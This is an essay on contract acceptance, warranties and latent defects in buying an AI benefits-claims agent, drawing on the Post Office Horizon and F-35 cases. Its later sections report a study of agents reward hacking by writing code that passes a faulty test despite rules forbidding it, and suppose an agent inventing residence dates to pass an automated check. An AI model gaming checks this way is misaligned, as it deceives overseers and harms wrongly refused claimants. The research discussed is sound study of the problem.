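In a user acceptance test, the people who will use the system try their own tasks on it. The agency's caseworkers might take a set of old claims from application to decision. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways From AI Implementation Dispute Resolution Roundtable At Loeb's AI Summit* (2026) attributes most software project failures to inadequate testing, including too little "day in the life" testing of this kind and too few tests under heavy load. The firm litigates such failures, so it probably sees few projects that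 succeed.

A pilot uses the system for real work on a small scale. In a parallel run, the old process continues and the buyer compares the two sets of results. Caseworkers would decide every claim as before, and the agent's decisions would have no effect. This is expensive because the agency does the work twice. But a parallel run covers claims as they arrive, so it is more likely than a written test plan to include someone with a pension, a disability and a period of residence abroad.

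At provisional acceptance, the buyer takes the system into use with a list of faults for the seller to correct. Final acceptance follows when the seller has corrected them, often after a set period without a serious failure. During the warranty period, the seller repairs faults that appear in use. Some contracts start the warranty at final acceptance and others at provisional acceptance. The earlier start is worse for the buyer, because part of the warranty passes while the seller is correcting known faults, which leaves less time for unknown ones to appear while they are still covered.

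The agency's $4 million contract might divide the price as follows, after a first payment of $400,000 on signature.

| Stage | Payment | Risk the agency takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Factory test | $800,000 | Losing its money if the seller fails before delivery |
| Site test | $400,000 | Faults in its own network and data |
| User acceptance test | $800,000 | Needs that its specification left out |
| Pilot or parallel run | None | Errors on live claims in a pilot, or the cost of double work in a parallel run |
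| Provisional acceptance | $1.2 million | Usually the loss of the right to reject, and the burden of proof |
| Final acceptance | $200,000 | Listed faults that it has agreed to live with |
| End of warranty | $200,000 | Repair of later faults, unless it can prove an exception such as latency |

These labels do not determine which stage counts as acceptance in law, so the contract should specify that stage. A late acceptance date is generally better for the buyer, who keeps the right to reject the system throughout the pilot. But a long pilot amounts to a more thorough inspection, so fewer of the faults found later will qualify as latent.

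### Severity classes, fault counts and retained money

Few large systems pass every test, so the parties usually agree in advance which faults will block acceptance. *FAR Overhaul* sorts faults, which it calls nonconformances, into three classes. A critical nonconformance is likely to endanger people or prevent an agency from performing a vital mission. A major one is likely to cause the item to fail or to make it materially less usable for its purpose. Anything less is minor. A contract can then limit the number of faults in each class, for example to no critical faults, three major ones and 20 minor ones.

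Both sides have a reason to argue about classification, because moving one fault from critical to major can release millions of dollars. With an AI system, they may also disagree about how to count faults. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 people for the same reason, the seller will count one fault and the agency may count 200. The contract should therefore limit both the number of separate causes and the error rate.

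Retention is money the buyer holds back to give the seller a reason to return and fix faults. In British building contracts it is commonly 3 to 5 per cent of each payment. The owner releases half of it at practical completion, when the building is ready to use, and the rest after a defects period of perhaps six or 12 months, during which the builder must repair faults. In *Mears v Costplan* (2019), the Court of Appeal explained that patent defects can prevent practical completion unless they are trifling, but latent defects cannot. The builder remains liable for latent defects after the defects period ends, and the owner usually has six years to sue, or 12 if the contract is a deed.

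A 12-month period takes a building through a winter and a summer, so the owner can see whether the roof leaks and the heating works. A benefits agent's working conditions also change, such as when benefit rates are updated each year or claims surge after a large local employer closes. A 90-day warranty could miss all such changes. Retention also provides limited security. At 5 per cent, the agency would hold $200,000, but it might need $6 million to review its old decisions.

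A longer warranty costs more, but *FAR Overhaul* notes that a buyer may offset some or all of that cost by inspecting less. For an AI agent, this trade could make sense where the extra inspection would have found little, though the agency would learn about the faults later and from real claims.

### Who agrees to conditional acceptance

Section 46.407 of *FAR Overhaul* has a procedure for accepting something the government knows is faulty. The contracting officer ordinarily first lets the contractor correct or replace it at no extra cost, if the delivery schedule allows. If the schedule doesn't allow that, the officer should ordinarily reject anything that is incomplete or has a critical or major nonconformance, but economy or urgency can justify accepting it.

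To accept a faulty item, the officer needs technical advice that the item is safe to use and will perform its intended purpose. The officer also needs information about the fault, a reasoned recommendation, a proposed adjustment to the contract and, if feasible, a request from the contractor. The office responsible for the technical requirements must agree before the officer accepts. If health is involved, the agency's responsible health official must also agree. For a minor fault, the office administering the contract can usually decide alone.

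If the fault is critical or major, the officer must also change the contract to give the government a lower price or something else of value. Under conditional acceptance, the officer must record the basis for the sum withheld. If correcting the agent's handling of foreign residence would cost $300,000, with a related profit of 10 per cent, the agency should generally withhold at least $330,000. That minimum includes nothing for the people the agent wrongly refuses in the meantime. An officer cannot estimate the cost of correcting a defect that nobody has found, so conditional acceptance only helps with known faults.

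### How the Post Office accepted Horizon

Horizon replaced paper accounts in Britain's post offices with a network of counter terminals. ICL Pathway, part of a computer company that Fujitsu owned, sold the system to Post Office Counters Ltd. It was also meant to handle welfare payments. According to Computer Weekly's *How Fujitsu became a central part of the Post Office scandal*, the government scrapped that part in 1999 and awarded ICL a £900 million fixed-price contract to computerise the branches.

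Some branches were already using Horizon by then. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, were struggling with it. Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999* quotes the report of a meeting that June, which recorded concern for their health and a feeling among some that "a tragedy was not far away".

The parties called a fault found during the trial an "acceptance incident" and graded it by severity, with category (a) the most severe. In a fax to the Post Office's solicitors on 13 August, Baines (1999), who worked on the commercial side of the project, listed four disputed incidents that the Post Office placed in category (a). Incident 218 concerned inadequate training in the cash account, the weekly statement that each branch had to balance. Incident 298 concerned terminals that froze and needed rebooting, and incident 369 concerned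 unreliable scanning. In incident 376, the cash account the Post Office derived from a branch's individual transactions did not match the one Horizon had produced.

The arguments over severity were detailed. In the Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Forms re Receipts and Payments Mismatch*, the Post Office's programme director refuses to lower the severity rating of the training incident from "high". The Post Office had sent extra staff to help branches, and thought that the helpdesks would otherwise have been overwhelmed when branches tried to balance their accounts. The buyer's own help had therefore made the system look better in the trial than it was. An AI pilot can hide faults in the same way if caseworkers correct the agent's mistakes without reporting them.

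The Post Office also had trouble inspecting the system's design. Review comments in the Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Horizon Project* (2025) record ICL Pathway's position that the buyer had no right to the full design. ICL Pathway had shown the design to named Post Office staff under a non-disclosure agreement, which let them tell colleagues whether it was satisfactory but not what was in it. Separately, the Post Office wanted design evidence that the system could revert to an earlier state and refused to rely on test results alone.

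On 20 August the parties agreed that Horizon had not achieved acceptance. They arranged a second test of certain parts of the system, in which only certain faults could count against it. Five weeks later, Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway's *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999) stated that acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved". Thirteen incidents in the upper two categories were still open, including all four from the August fax. ICL Pathway promised only "reasonable endeavours" to fix them, even where a repair plan appeared to impose an absolute duty.

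Post Office Counters did get some protection from its agreement with ICL Pathway. It would rebuild cash accounts from transaction data every week and compare them with Horizon's, and ICL Pathway would pay £228,000 for this, plus £229 for every discrepancy reported. ICL Pathway would also indemnify Post Office Counters for certain losses arising before ICL Pathway had installed new software to detect accounting errors. Post Office Counters retained 25 per cent of the large progress payments, and it could postpone the next phase of the rollout if the system had not met agreed targets by 24 November or mid-January.

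The target for incident 376 sensibly combined an error rate with a rule about causes, an approach that would suit an AI agent too. No more than 0.6 per cent of cash accounts could contain a discrepancy, and none could result from a cause that ICL Pathway had already reported as fixed. ICL Pathway had to analyse every new cause and submit a repair plan within ten days. But across the planned 18,527 outlets, the limit would still allow about 111 faulty accounts a week. Both sets of accounts also came from Horizon's data, so a transaction that Horizon recorded wrongly at the counter could be wrong in both.

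The payment schedule encouraged the parties to continue the rollout. The first progress payment, of £90 million, would fall to £80 million if ICL Pathway had installed Horizon in at least 1,600 but fewer than 1,800 outlets by 13 November. The new rollout schedule brought the total to 1,802 by that date and then paused installation until 24 January. The parties were also worried enough about incident 376 to require ICL Pathway to help satisfy the Post Office's auditors, so that the auditors would not have to qualify their report on the Post Office's accounts.

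The system missed at least one of the November targets. Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway signed their *Third Supplemental Agreement* (2000) on 19 January. In it, the Post Office acknowledged that it now had the right to postpone the rollout and agreed not to use it. The parties also rewrote the January target for discrepancies. They shortened the measuring period, which had already ended a week earlier, and excluded several kinds of error from the count. ICL Pathway promised to prevent errors caused by its own staff's "incorrect manual adjustment of data" and to correct software that confused plus and minus signs. It warranted that it had analysed its new controls with reasonable skill and care, which is much weaker than a warranty that branch accounts would be right.

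### What was known about Horizon, and what was latent

The mismatched accounts, frozen terminals and poor training were known faults, so the Post Office could hardly have called them latent. Its protection came from the repair plans, the indemnity and the right to stop. In evidence published by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2024), one witness found it "very surprising" that anyone who knew about incident 376 could have thought Horizon evidence safe beyond reasonable doubt. Computer Weekly reported that the public inquiry's IT expert also singled out that incident and told the inquiry that the integrity of the accounting data was fundamental to the system.

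Other faults came to light much later. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a claim by more than 500 subpostmasters. He examined a list of 29 alleged bugs and found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He also found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust".

Three of the Horizon bugs differ in whether they could have been present when the Post Office accepted the system in 1999. The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, could make a transfer between counters appear twice. It went back to 2000, although the Post Office's main account of it concerned events in 2005. Fujitsu issued a fix in 2006. The bug may have been latent at acceptance, because it came from the underlying software that copied data between terminals and appeared only when that copying failed. A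 second bug, which made receipts and payments disagree, affected about 60 branches when the Post Office moved to a new version of Horizon in 2010. The Dalmellington bug, which could record one delivery of cash several times, also belonged to the new version, and Fujitsu later traced 112 occurrences at 88 branches. If these two later bugs entered with the 2010 version, they were not defects in the system the Post Office had accepted in 1999.

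The court was deciding a dispute between the Post Office and its subpostmasters, so it did not rule on whether any bug was latent under the supply contract. The subpostmasters had no part in the acceptance, yet many bore the loss. The Post Office demanded that they cover false shortfalls that Horizon had produced, and courts across Britain convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. People whom an AI agent wrongly refuses would be in a similar position, because a retention or an indemnity protects the agency that bought the system.

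The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the "disastrous" human impact (Post Office Horizon Inquiry, 2025). The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system was capable of error, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. That finding concerns what they knew while the system was in use, and does not settle whether the Post Office should have accepted it in 1999. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report and described even that as "deeply unlikely".

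### How the Pentagon accepted unfinished F-35s

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package of new computer hardware and software for the F-35. Many of the aircraft's planned weapons and sensors depend on it. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, began building jets with the new hardware before the software was ready, and in July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting them. Lockheed kept building jets and parked them at its own sites, perhaps as many as 124 by the end of June 2024. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon still withholding F-35 payments to Lockheed over upgrade delays* (2024) cites that estimate from Bloomberg, along with a figure of about $7 million withheld per jet.

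In July 2024 the Pentagon relented and began accepting the jets provisionally, for training only. Officials thought it too risky to leave over 100 aircraft parked at the contractor's facilities, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, explains that the programme had stabilised the software by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the head of the programme told Congress the international F-35 partnership had also agreed to take the early software.

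The programme withheld part of the payment for each jet delivered with missing functions. GAO puts the sum at about $5 million per jet, or about 6 per cent of the roughly $80 million cost of an F-35A. The programme would release part of it when Lockheed met criteria such as showing that weapons worked. In January 2025 it reduced the sum to about $3.8 million because Lockheed had met some of the criteria, FlightGlobal reported. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 of these jets, so at $3.8 million each the withheld money would come to about $660 million.

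Other payments weakened the pressure on Lockheed. It forfeited $60 million in fees for TR-3 work, according to the programme office. But GAO found that once officials realised Lockheed would miss its on-time delivery bonuses, they redirected more than $100 million of the bonus money to pay the company for software laboratory capacity. A similar amount went to repairs, hardware and test equipment. Some of this spending may have helped to finish the upgrade, but it also let Lockheed earn money it would otherwise have lost for being late.

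The missing combat functions and much of the software's instability were known when the Pentagon accepted the jets. Test pilots had already found that the software didn't start reliably. Further faults emerged after acceptance. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) quotes the testing office's judgment that TR-3 was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025, partly because of "ongoing discovery of deficiencies". That judgment concerned a software version that was not fully tested, so it doesn't prove that every new deficiency was already in the accepted jets.

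The wider F-35 programme has clearer candidates for latent defects. When Lockheed wants to deliver a jet that doesn't fully meet the specification, it submits a major variance request. GAO counted 830 separate requests, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Many arose from durability tests, which simulate years of flying, or from maintenance inspections. These found parts that had cracked or corroded early, or would need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Such a weakness may have been latent in jets that the government accepted before the test revealed it. Once the weakness was known, the government could negotiate a lower price for later jets that had it.

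According to DOT&E, the US services had received 158 TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025, none of them capable of combat. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US F-35s could perform all their missions only 25 per cent of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 38 per cent in 2021. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to accepting jets with unfinished software, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion work.

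The public can't read GAO's newer report on production and the upgrade, which American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* dates to 25 June 2026. The Pentagon marked it as controlled unclassified information, a label that restricts distribution without making a document secret. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) adds that the Pentagon had never before withheld an entire report in this annual series, and that Britain's defence ministry had not seen the new one. The US military has meanwhile kept accepting incomplete jets. Lockheed has delivered six F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without radars because a new radar model is late, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*.

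The Pentagon at least limited the unfinished jets to training, whereas the Post Office used Horizon for real accounts while repairs continued. The benefits agency could follow the Pentagon's approach by accepting the agent provisionally for a restricted job, such as drafting decisions that a caseworker must approve. The agency would pay the balance when it was ready to let the agent refuse claims by itself.

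### What guidance for AI adds

*System Acceptance Testing*, part of a framework for financial institutions from the open-source software foundation FINOS, changes the usual software test in two ways. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so a tester should check whether the answer contains the right information instead of looking for an exact match. A pass rate below 100 per cent will probably be acceptable, so the parties need to agree on a quality threshold.

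The agent could meet the accuracy threshold and still have a serious fault. If the agency requires 99 per cent accuracy on 3,000 cases, the agent can fail 30 of them, and all 30 might involve disabled people who have lived abroad. To guard against this, FINOS also requires the institution to resolve and retest every critical and high-priority issue before acceptance. It recommends testing with unusual cases and demographically varied data, and testing for invented facts and prompt injection, in which text inside a document gives the model unauthorised instructions. An agency could plant such an instruction in a sample claim form.

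The framework ends with a formal sign-off that records any accepted risks or limitations. Because a buyer can lose its rights over a defect it knew about, the agency should use the sign-off to list specific errors, how often each occurred, and which ones the seller must still correct.

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems from the engineering association IEEE, covers more of the purchase. It has processes for defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring performance afterwards, so checking starts before the buyer commits and continues after it signs. Loeb & Loeb similarly advise buyers, before they commit, to see the AI functions work on their own data and to confirm that the same version has succeeded at a comparable organisation. Because the standard describes a process, the parties still have to agree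 on the error rate, the retention and the length of the warranty. For the benefits agency, monitoring might mean that caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again every month, and that the seller must investigate each disagreement while the agency is still holding back part of the payment.

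## Is behaviour that appears only in a new context a defect that existed at acceptance?

The benefits agency's claim over the October refusals depends on the fault having already been in the agent on 1 March. The seller will say that the agent passed its tests and that nobody complained for seven months. The agency will answer that nobody has altered the model since, so anything wrong with it in October was wrong with it in March. That is a good answer for a model with fixed weights, but it does not by itself show that the agent was defective under the contract, because every model will behave badly in some circumstances and the contract forbids only some of that behaviour.

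### The argument from fixed weights

Step by step, the agency's argument runs like this:

1. A latent defect must have existed at acceptance.
2. The model's weights have not changed since acceptance.
3. Together with the rest of the system, those weights determine how likely the agent is to give any particular answer to any particular claim, including claims that nobody has yet submitted.
4. On 1 March the agent was therefore already likely to refuse people with a pension, a disability and a period of residence abroad.
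5. The contract required it to assess those people correctly.
6. The agent therefore failed to conform on 1 March, although the failure became visible only later.

Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even in the cupboard, and if someone drops it, the breakage manifests the fragility it already had. Judges already reason this way about machines, as the board did with the metal fatigue in *General Electric*, and the French rule on undeveloped defects rests on the same idea.

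This question is in one way easier to answer for an AI model than for a machine part. Metal weakens with use, so the seller of a part can blame its failure on the buyer's handling, but running a model doesn't change its weights.

It is also a harder case, because an engineer can cut open a clutch and point to the flaw, but nobody can yet reliably locate a disposition to refuse wrongly among billions of weights. Usually the only evidence of the disposition is the behaviour. This matters because lawyers disagree about what a defect is. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* proposes that American product liability law should define a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations, rather than as a flaw in the blueprint. A similar definition in contract law would help the agency by letting it prove a defect without explaining it. But the seller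 might then argue that the defect began with the first malfunction. That can't be right in general, because every latent defect would then date from its first symptom, and the exception for latent defects would cover nothing. It makes more sense to treat the malfunction as evidence of an earlier condition.

### Replay and random outputs

The agency can test the fourth step by replay, running the accepted version again on the claim that later failed. This requires more than the weights, because the agent's answer also depends on its standing instructions, its settings, the surrounding software and whatever it looked up in a database that day. If the seller hosts the model, the contract should require the seller to keep the whole accepted version available for as long as the agency can bring a legal claim.

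English courts would probably admit such evidence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English law treats harm caused by AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects expert witnesses to review prompts and run different scenarios to test how a system arrived at its output. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that simulations comparing different inputs or safeguards could help prove causation. If a defendant failed to keep relevant records, a court could draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The statement does not bind the courts. These passages also concern what caused a loss, not when a defect began, but the same experiment can address both questions, and a seller that had deleted the accepted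 version might face the same inferences.

One replay proves very little, because a language model's output is partly random. The model normally picks each word or word fragment by a weighted draw from the likely candidates. Even with this randomness set to zero, small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can change the answer. If the accepted version wrongly refuses a certain claim 30 per cent of the time, a single replay has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and ten replays in a row will all give it about 3 per cent of the time.

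The agency should therefore compare failure rates, for example by running the failed claim 200 times on the accepted version and 200 times on the system as it stood in October.

| Wrongful refusals, accepted version | Wrongful refusals, October system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 62 of 200 | The fault was there on 1 March |
| 2 of 200 | 60 of 200 | Something that changed after 1 March caused most of the refusals |
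| 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | The original refusal was probably a rare random error |

With 60 refusals in 200 runs, the true rate is probably between about 24 and 37 per cent. With two, it is probably below about 4 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference in the second row. The third row shows why it matters how the agency chose its claim. If an agent errs at random once in 1,000 claims, it will make about 1,000 errors in a million, and it will decide nearly all of those claims correctly on replay. The agency should also replay other claims with the same combination of circumstances, and matched claims without the foreign residence. If the first group fails 30 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent, the agency has found a pattern.

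### What changed after 1 March

In the simplest case, nothing has changed except that the agent has received a kind of claim that was missing from the tests. Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, imagines a cleaning robot in a flat where a €500 vase stands on a table shaped like a tree. The robot's neural network mistakes the table for a real tree further away, and the robot drives into it. Hacker uses the example to ask whether the cleaning company answers for the robot as it would for an employee, but it also illustrates a disposition that was present before the accident. The robot would have hit that table on the day it left the factory, although nobody could have foreseen that particular mistake from outside.

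Such gaps are hard to predict from a system's successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems are "still failing at some seemingly simple tasks" (quoted in Vandercruyssen and Savill's 2026 summary). An agent that handles the agency's hardest disability cases may therefore still fail on an easy one with a foreign address. If the agency replays such claims on the accepted version and it refuses them at the October rate, the agency has good evidence that the disposition already existed at acceptance.

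Suppose the agency introduces a new claim form in July that moves the claimant's residence history to a table on the last page. The agent misses the table, concludes that the claimant has never lived in the country, and refuses the claim. Replaying the claim on the accepted version will reproduce the refusal, because the weights are the same. But the contract may not have required the agent to read a form that did not yet exist. If the contract specified the form then in use, the agency has a weak case. If it ran for five years and both parties knew that the agency revises its forms every spring, a court could well find that the agent had to cope with ordinary revisions.

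A change in the law is different. If the legislature relaxes the residence rule in July and the agent keeps applying the old one, both versions will refuse the same claimant in a replay, even though that refusal was correct on 1 March. Replay can show that the agent's behaviour has stayed the same, but not that it was always a breach. The agency would need a separate promise from the seller to keep the agent up to date.

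The third possibility is that the seller has updated the model. If only the new version fails, the accepted system did not have the defect, just as two of the Horizon bugs seem to have arrived with the 2010 version. The agency must then rely on any duties the seller has regarding updates. If both versions fail equally often, the update does not affect when the defect arose. Often an update will make an existing failure more frequent, for example by raising the refusal rate from 5 to 30 per cent. The agency could then call the original 5 per cent a latent defect if that rate already breached the contract, but not the increase.

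European product liability law accounts for updates by moving the date at which defectiveness is assessed. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) explains that the new EU directive covers software. According to the law firm Freshfields, the directive abandons the "factory gate principle" for digital products, so a court can judge defectiveness at the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has kept control. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates injured people, not disappointed buyers, so it will not change the acceptance date in the agency's contract. *Die kaufrechtliche Mängelgewährleistung smarter Produkte* (Felk, 2024) contrasts the fixed date in German sales law with the changing risk of a connected product.

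The agency may also have changed the system. If it trained the model further on its old decisions, the weights are new, and the argument from fixed weights no longer works without a replay on the original weights. If it only edited the standing instructions, the weights are unchanged, but the model now receives different text before each claim. Suppose a manager added "Refuse claims with incomplete residence evidence" in June, and the agent then began refusing people whose evidence was complete but foreign. The seller would say that the agency caused this. The agency could reply that the instruction was sensible and that the seller had advertised an agent the agency's staff could configure.

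When one side has changed the model and the other has changed the instructions, the agency should replay the claim with all four combinations of old and new. If both models refuse only under the new instructions, the instructions triggered the refusals. But the accepted model was already disposed to misapply those instructions, so the parties would have to argue about whether the contract covered reasonable changes to them.

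### When the new context is another agent

In the last variant, the agency connects its claims agent to a second agent that checks documents, and the two share a log of finished cases. The second agent has learned that an automatic check passes any file in which every date field is filled in, so it invents missing residence dates. Soon the claims agent is inventing them too, although nobody has changed its weights or instructions.

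In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied something close to this with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer it expected.

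Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each teammate's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw a record containing cheating code labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

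The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This variation supports the agency's argument. If the shared record alone explained the cheating, every model would have cheated, so the models must have differed before they saw the record. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

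Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did so when the record included a note that auditors had since overturned the approval. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat carried no label, and only 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning.

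The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the influence seems to have come from the conversation itself. The benefits agency's replay must therefore include everything the agent had read before it reached the failed claim. If the agency replayed the claim alone, it would probably get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that the accepted agent was sound.

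Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A buyer that tested a large team only on a problem like the second would have found nothing wrong.

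An ordinary acceptance test of one agent probably would not have revealed any of this. Such a test seldom contains an impossible task, so the agent has no occasion to cheat. A buyer that did include impossible tasks would have seen a cheating rate near 7 per cent and had no reason to expect 94. Yet several of the experiments needed no real team. Vaid gave individual agents a planted record containing a cheat that an earlier agent had written. Even without the record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they read one extra sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, four of 68 cheated.

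The benefits agency could easily have run a similar test by giving its agent a made-up log in which invented dates had passed the check. Whether a reasonable inspection would have included that test depends largely on the agency's plans. If the agency always planned to connect a second agent, the seller can argue that the agency should have run the test, especially if it accepted the system after Vaid's results appeared in November 2026. If it had no such plan, the defect is easier to call latent, but the contract is less likely to have covered that use.

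The more foreseeable a new context was, the easier it is for the buyer to show that the contract covered it, but the harder it is to show that a reasonable inspection would have missed the defect. A defect is most likely to qualify as latent when it appears in contexts that clearly fall within the agreed use but are too numerous to test one by one, such as unusual combinations of pension, disability and residence.

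Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so extending the results to invented residence dates is reasoning by analogy. However, lawmakers have already allowed for the general idea. Freshfields notes that the EU directive requires courts assessing a product to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products used together with it, including through interconnection.

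### Silence, tolerated errors and unforeseen uses

A seller can accept all of this about dispositions and still deny that there was any breach. It might argue that the contract never mentions foreign residence. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the UKJT sees no need for new contractual principles here, and the ordinary rules on interpretation and implied terms continue to apply. The agency should do well under those rules, because it bought an agent to sort benefit claims and some claimants have lived abroad. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, suggest listing prohibited actions in the contract and testing the agent against the list before acceptance. A ban on entering dates that no document supports would apply whatever the form, the claimant or the neighbouring agent, so it would matter much less whether the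 contract mentioned the context.

Such a dispute will usually begin with what the parties agreed in writing. In what appears to be an invented example, Taylor Wessing (2025) describe a council suing its supplier over an AI system that caused hours of gridlock. The supplier blames the company behind the underlying model, but the first issue is what the supplier had promised to deliver.

The seller may have a stronger argument if the agency accepted the agent at 97 per cent accuracy, because the contract then allows 30,000 errors in a million claims. The troublesome combination occurs in perhaps 200 claims a year. The agent could wrongly refuse all of them and stay well within the limit. The few undersized bolts in *Kaminer Construction* were a defect because the specification applied to every bolt, but an accuracy clause does not require the agent to decide any particular claim correctly.

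The agency therefore needs to rely on another term of the contract. A duty to decide claims lawfully, or not to discriminate against disabled people, would apply alongside the accuracy figure, and 200 errors with one cause would be good evidence of a breach. Without such a term, the agency could argue that the parties meant to tolerate scattered mistakes but not the exclusion of a whole group. A court might agree, but the 97 per cent figure is clear, and the seller would say it set its price on that basis. A safer contract would set a minimum accuracy for each important group of claimants as well as for all claimants together.

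EM Law (2026) report that contracts for AI services now commonly state that the supplier does not guarantee error-free output and that the customer alone must verify it. European consumer law limits such terms. Under Directive 2019/770, on digital content and services, a trader can fall below the usual standard only if it told the consumer that a particular characteristic did so, and the consumer expressly and separately agreed. Jacquemin (2023), in *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content*, argues that consumers cannot agree in this way to unexpected outputs, because the output does not yet exist when they make the contract and they can't consent to a deviation they are unaware of.

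Jacquemin's first reason would work against the benefits agency, because if the deviation does not exist until the output does, there was no defect on 1 March. But the wrongful refusal of a particular person in October is a new event, separate from the tendency to refuse such people, which may have existed as long as the weights have. Jacquemin's second reason is enough to support his conclusion, because a consumer who has never heard of the tendency can't have agreed to it.

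Under the directive, if a fault appears within a year of a single supply, the trader must also prove that the product conformed when it was supplied. A consumer who discovered the October refusals would benefit from that rule, but a public agency would not. According to the text that Lexploria reproduces, the directive leaves general national rules on hidden defects in place, so a French consumer, for example, could also rely on those.

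Fitness for purpose is similarly limited, because it covers only some uses. If caseworkers start using the claims agent to draft dismissal letters and it gets employment law wrong, the model has a real weakness but the seller is not in breach. The UKJT makes a similar distinction in negligence. According to Freshfields, it thinks developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath many products, are usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Liability is more likely for developers of narrowly targeted applications. This helps a buyer whose seller built a product for one job. A consultancy that sells a benefits agent knows what it is for, even if the developer of the underlying model has never heard of the agency.

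### Can any behaviour count as a disposition?

A strange enough input can make a language model produce almost any text. If every such output reveals a disposition that the model had on 1 March, then every failure of an unchanged model existed at acceptance, and the requirement excludes none of them.

The agency should concede most of this. Every window will also break if something hits it hard enough, and that is true from the day the builder installs it, but this doesn't make every window defective. A window that breaks in an ordinary wind is defective, because windows are supposed to withstand wind. An AI agent needs a similar standard, set by the contract or the law's default rules, for which contexts it should handle and how often it may fail in them. An unchanged model has a latent defect if the accepted version fails more often than allowed in a context the standard covers, and a reasonable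 inspection would have missed the problem. The timing of the failure then matters much less than what the seller promised and what the buyer should have tested.

Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, also discuss whether an AI system is deterministic separately from what counts as an error in it. Someone who could predict a system's behaviour exactly would still need to know how it ought to behave in order to identify an error.

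Scholars disagree about whether existing law can supply that standard. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* that Australian consumer law needs a rebuilt test of defectiveness for AI, whereas the UKJT thinks English judges can adapt existing doctrines. The UKJT's view seems more plausible for a buyer with a detailed contract, since the contract describes what the system should do. Nguyen's argument is stronger where nobody wrote a specification and a court has to decide what people may reasonably expect from a kind of product that changes every few months.

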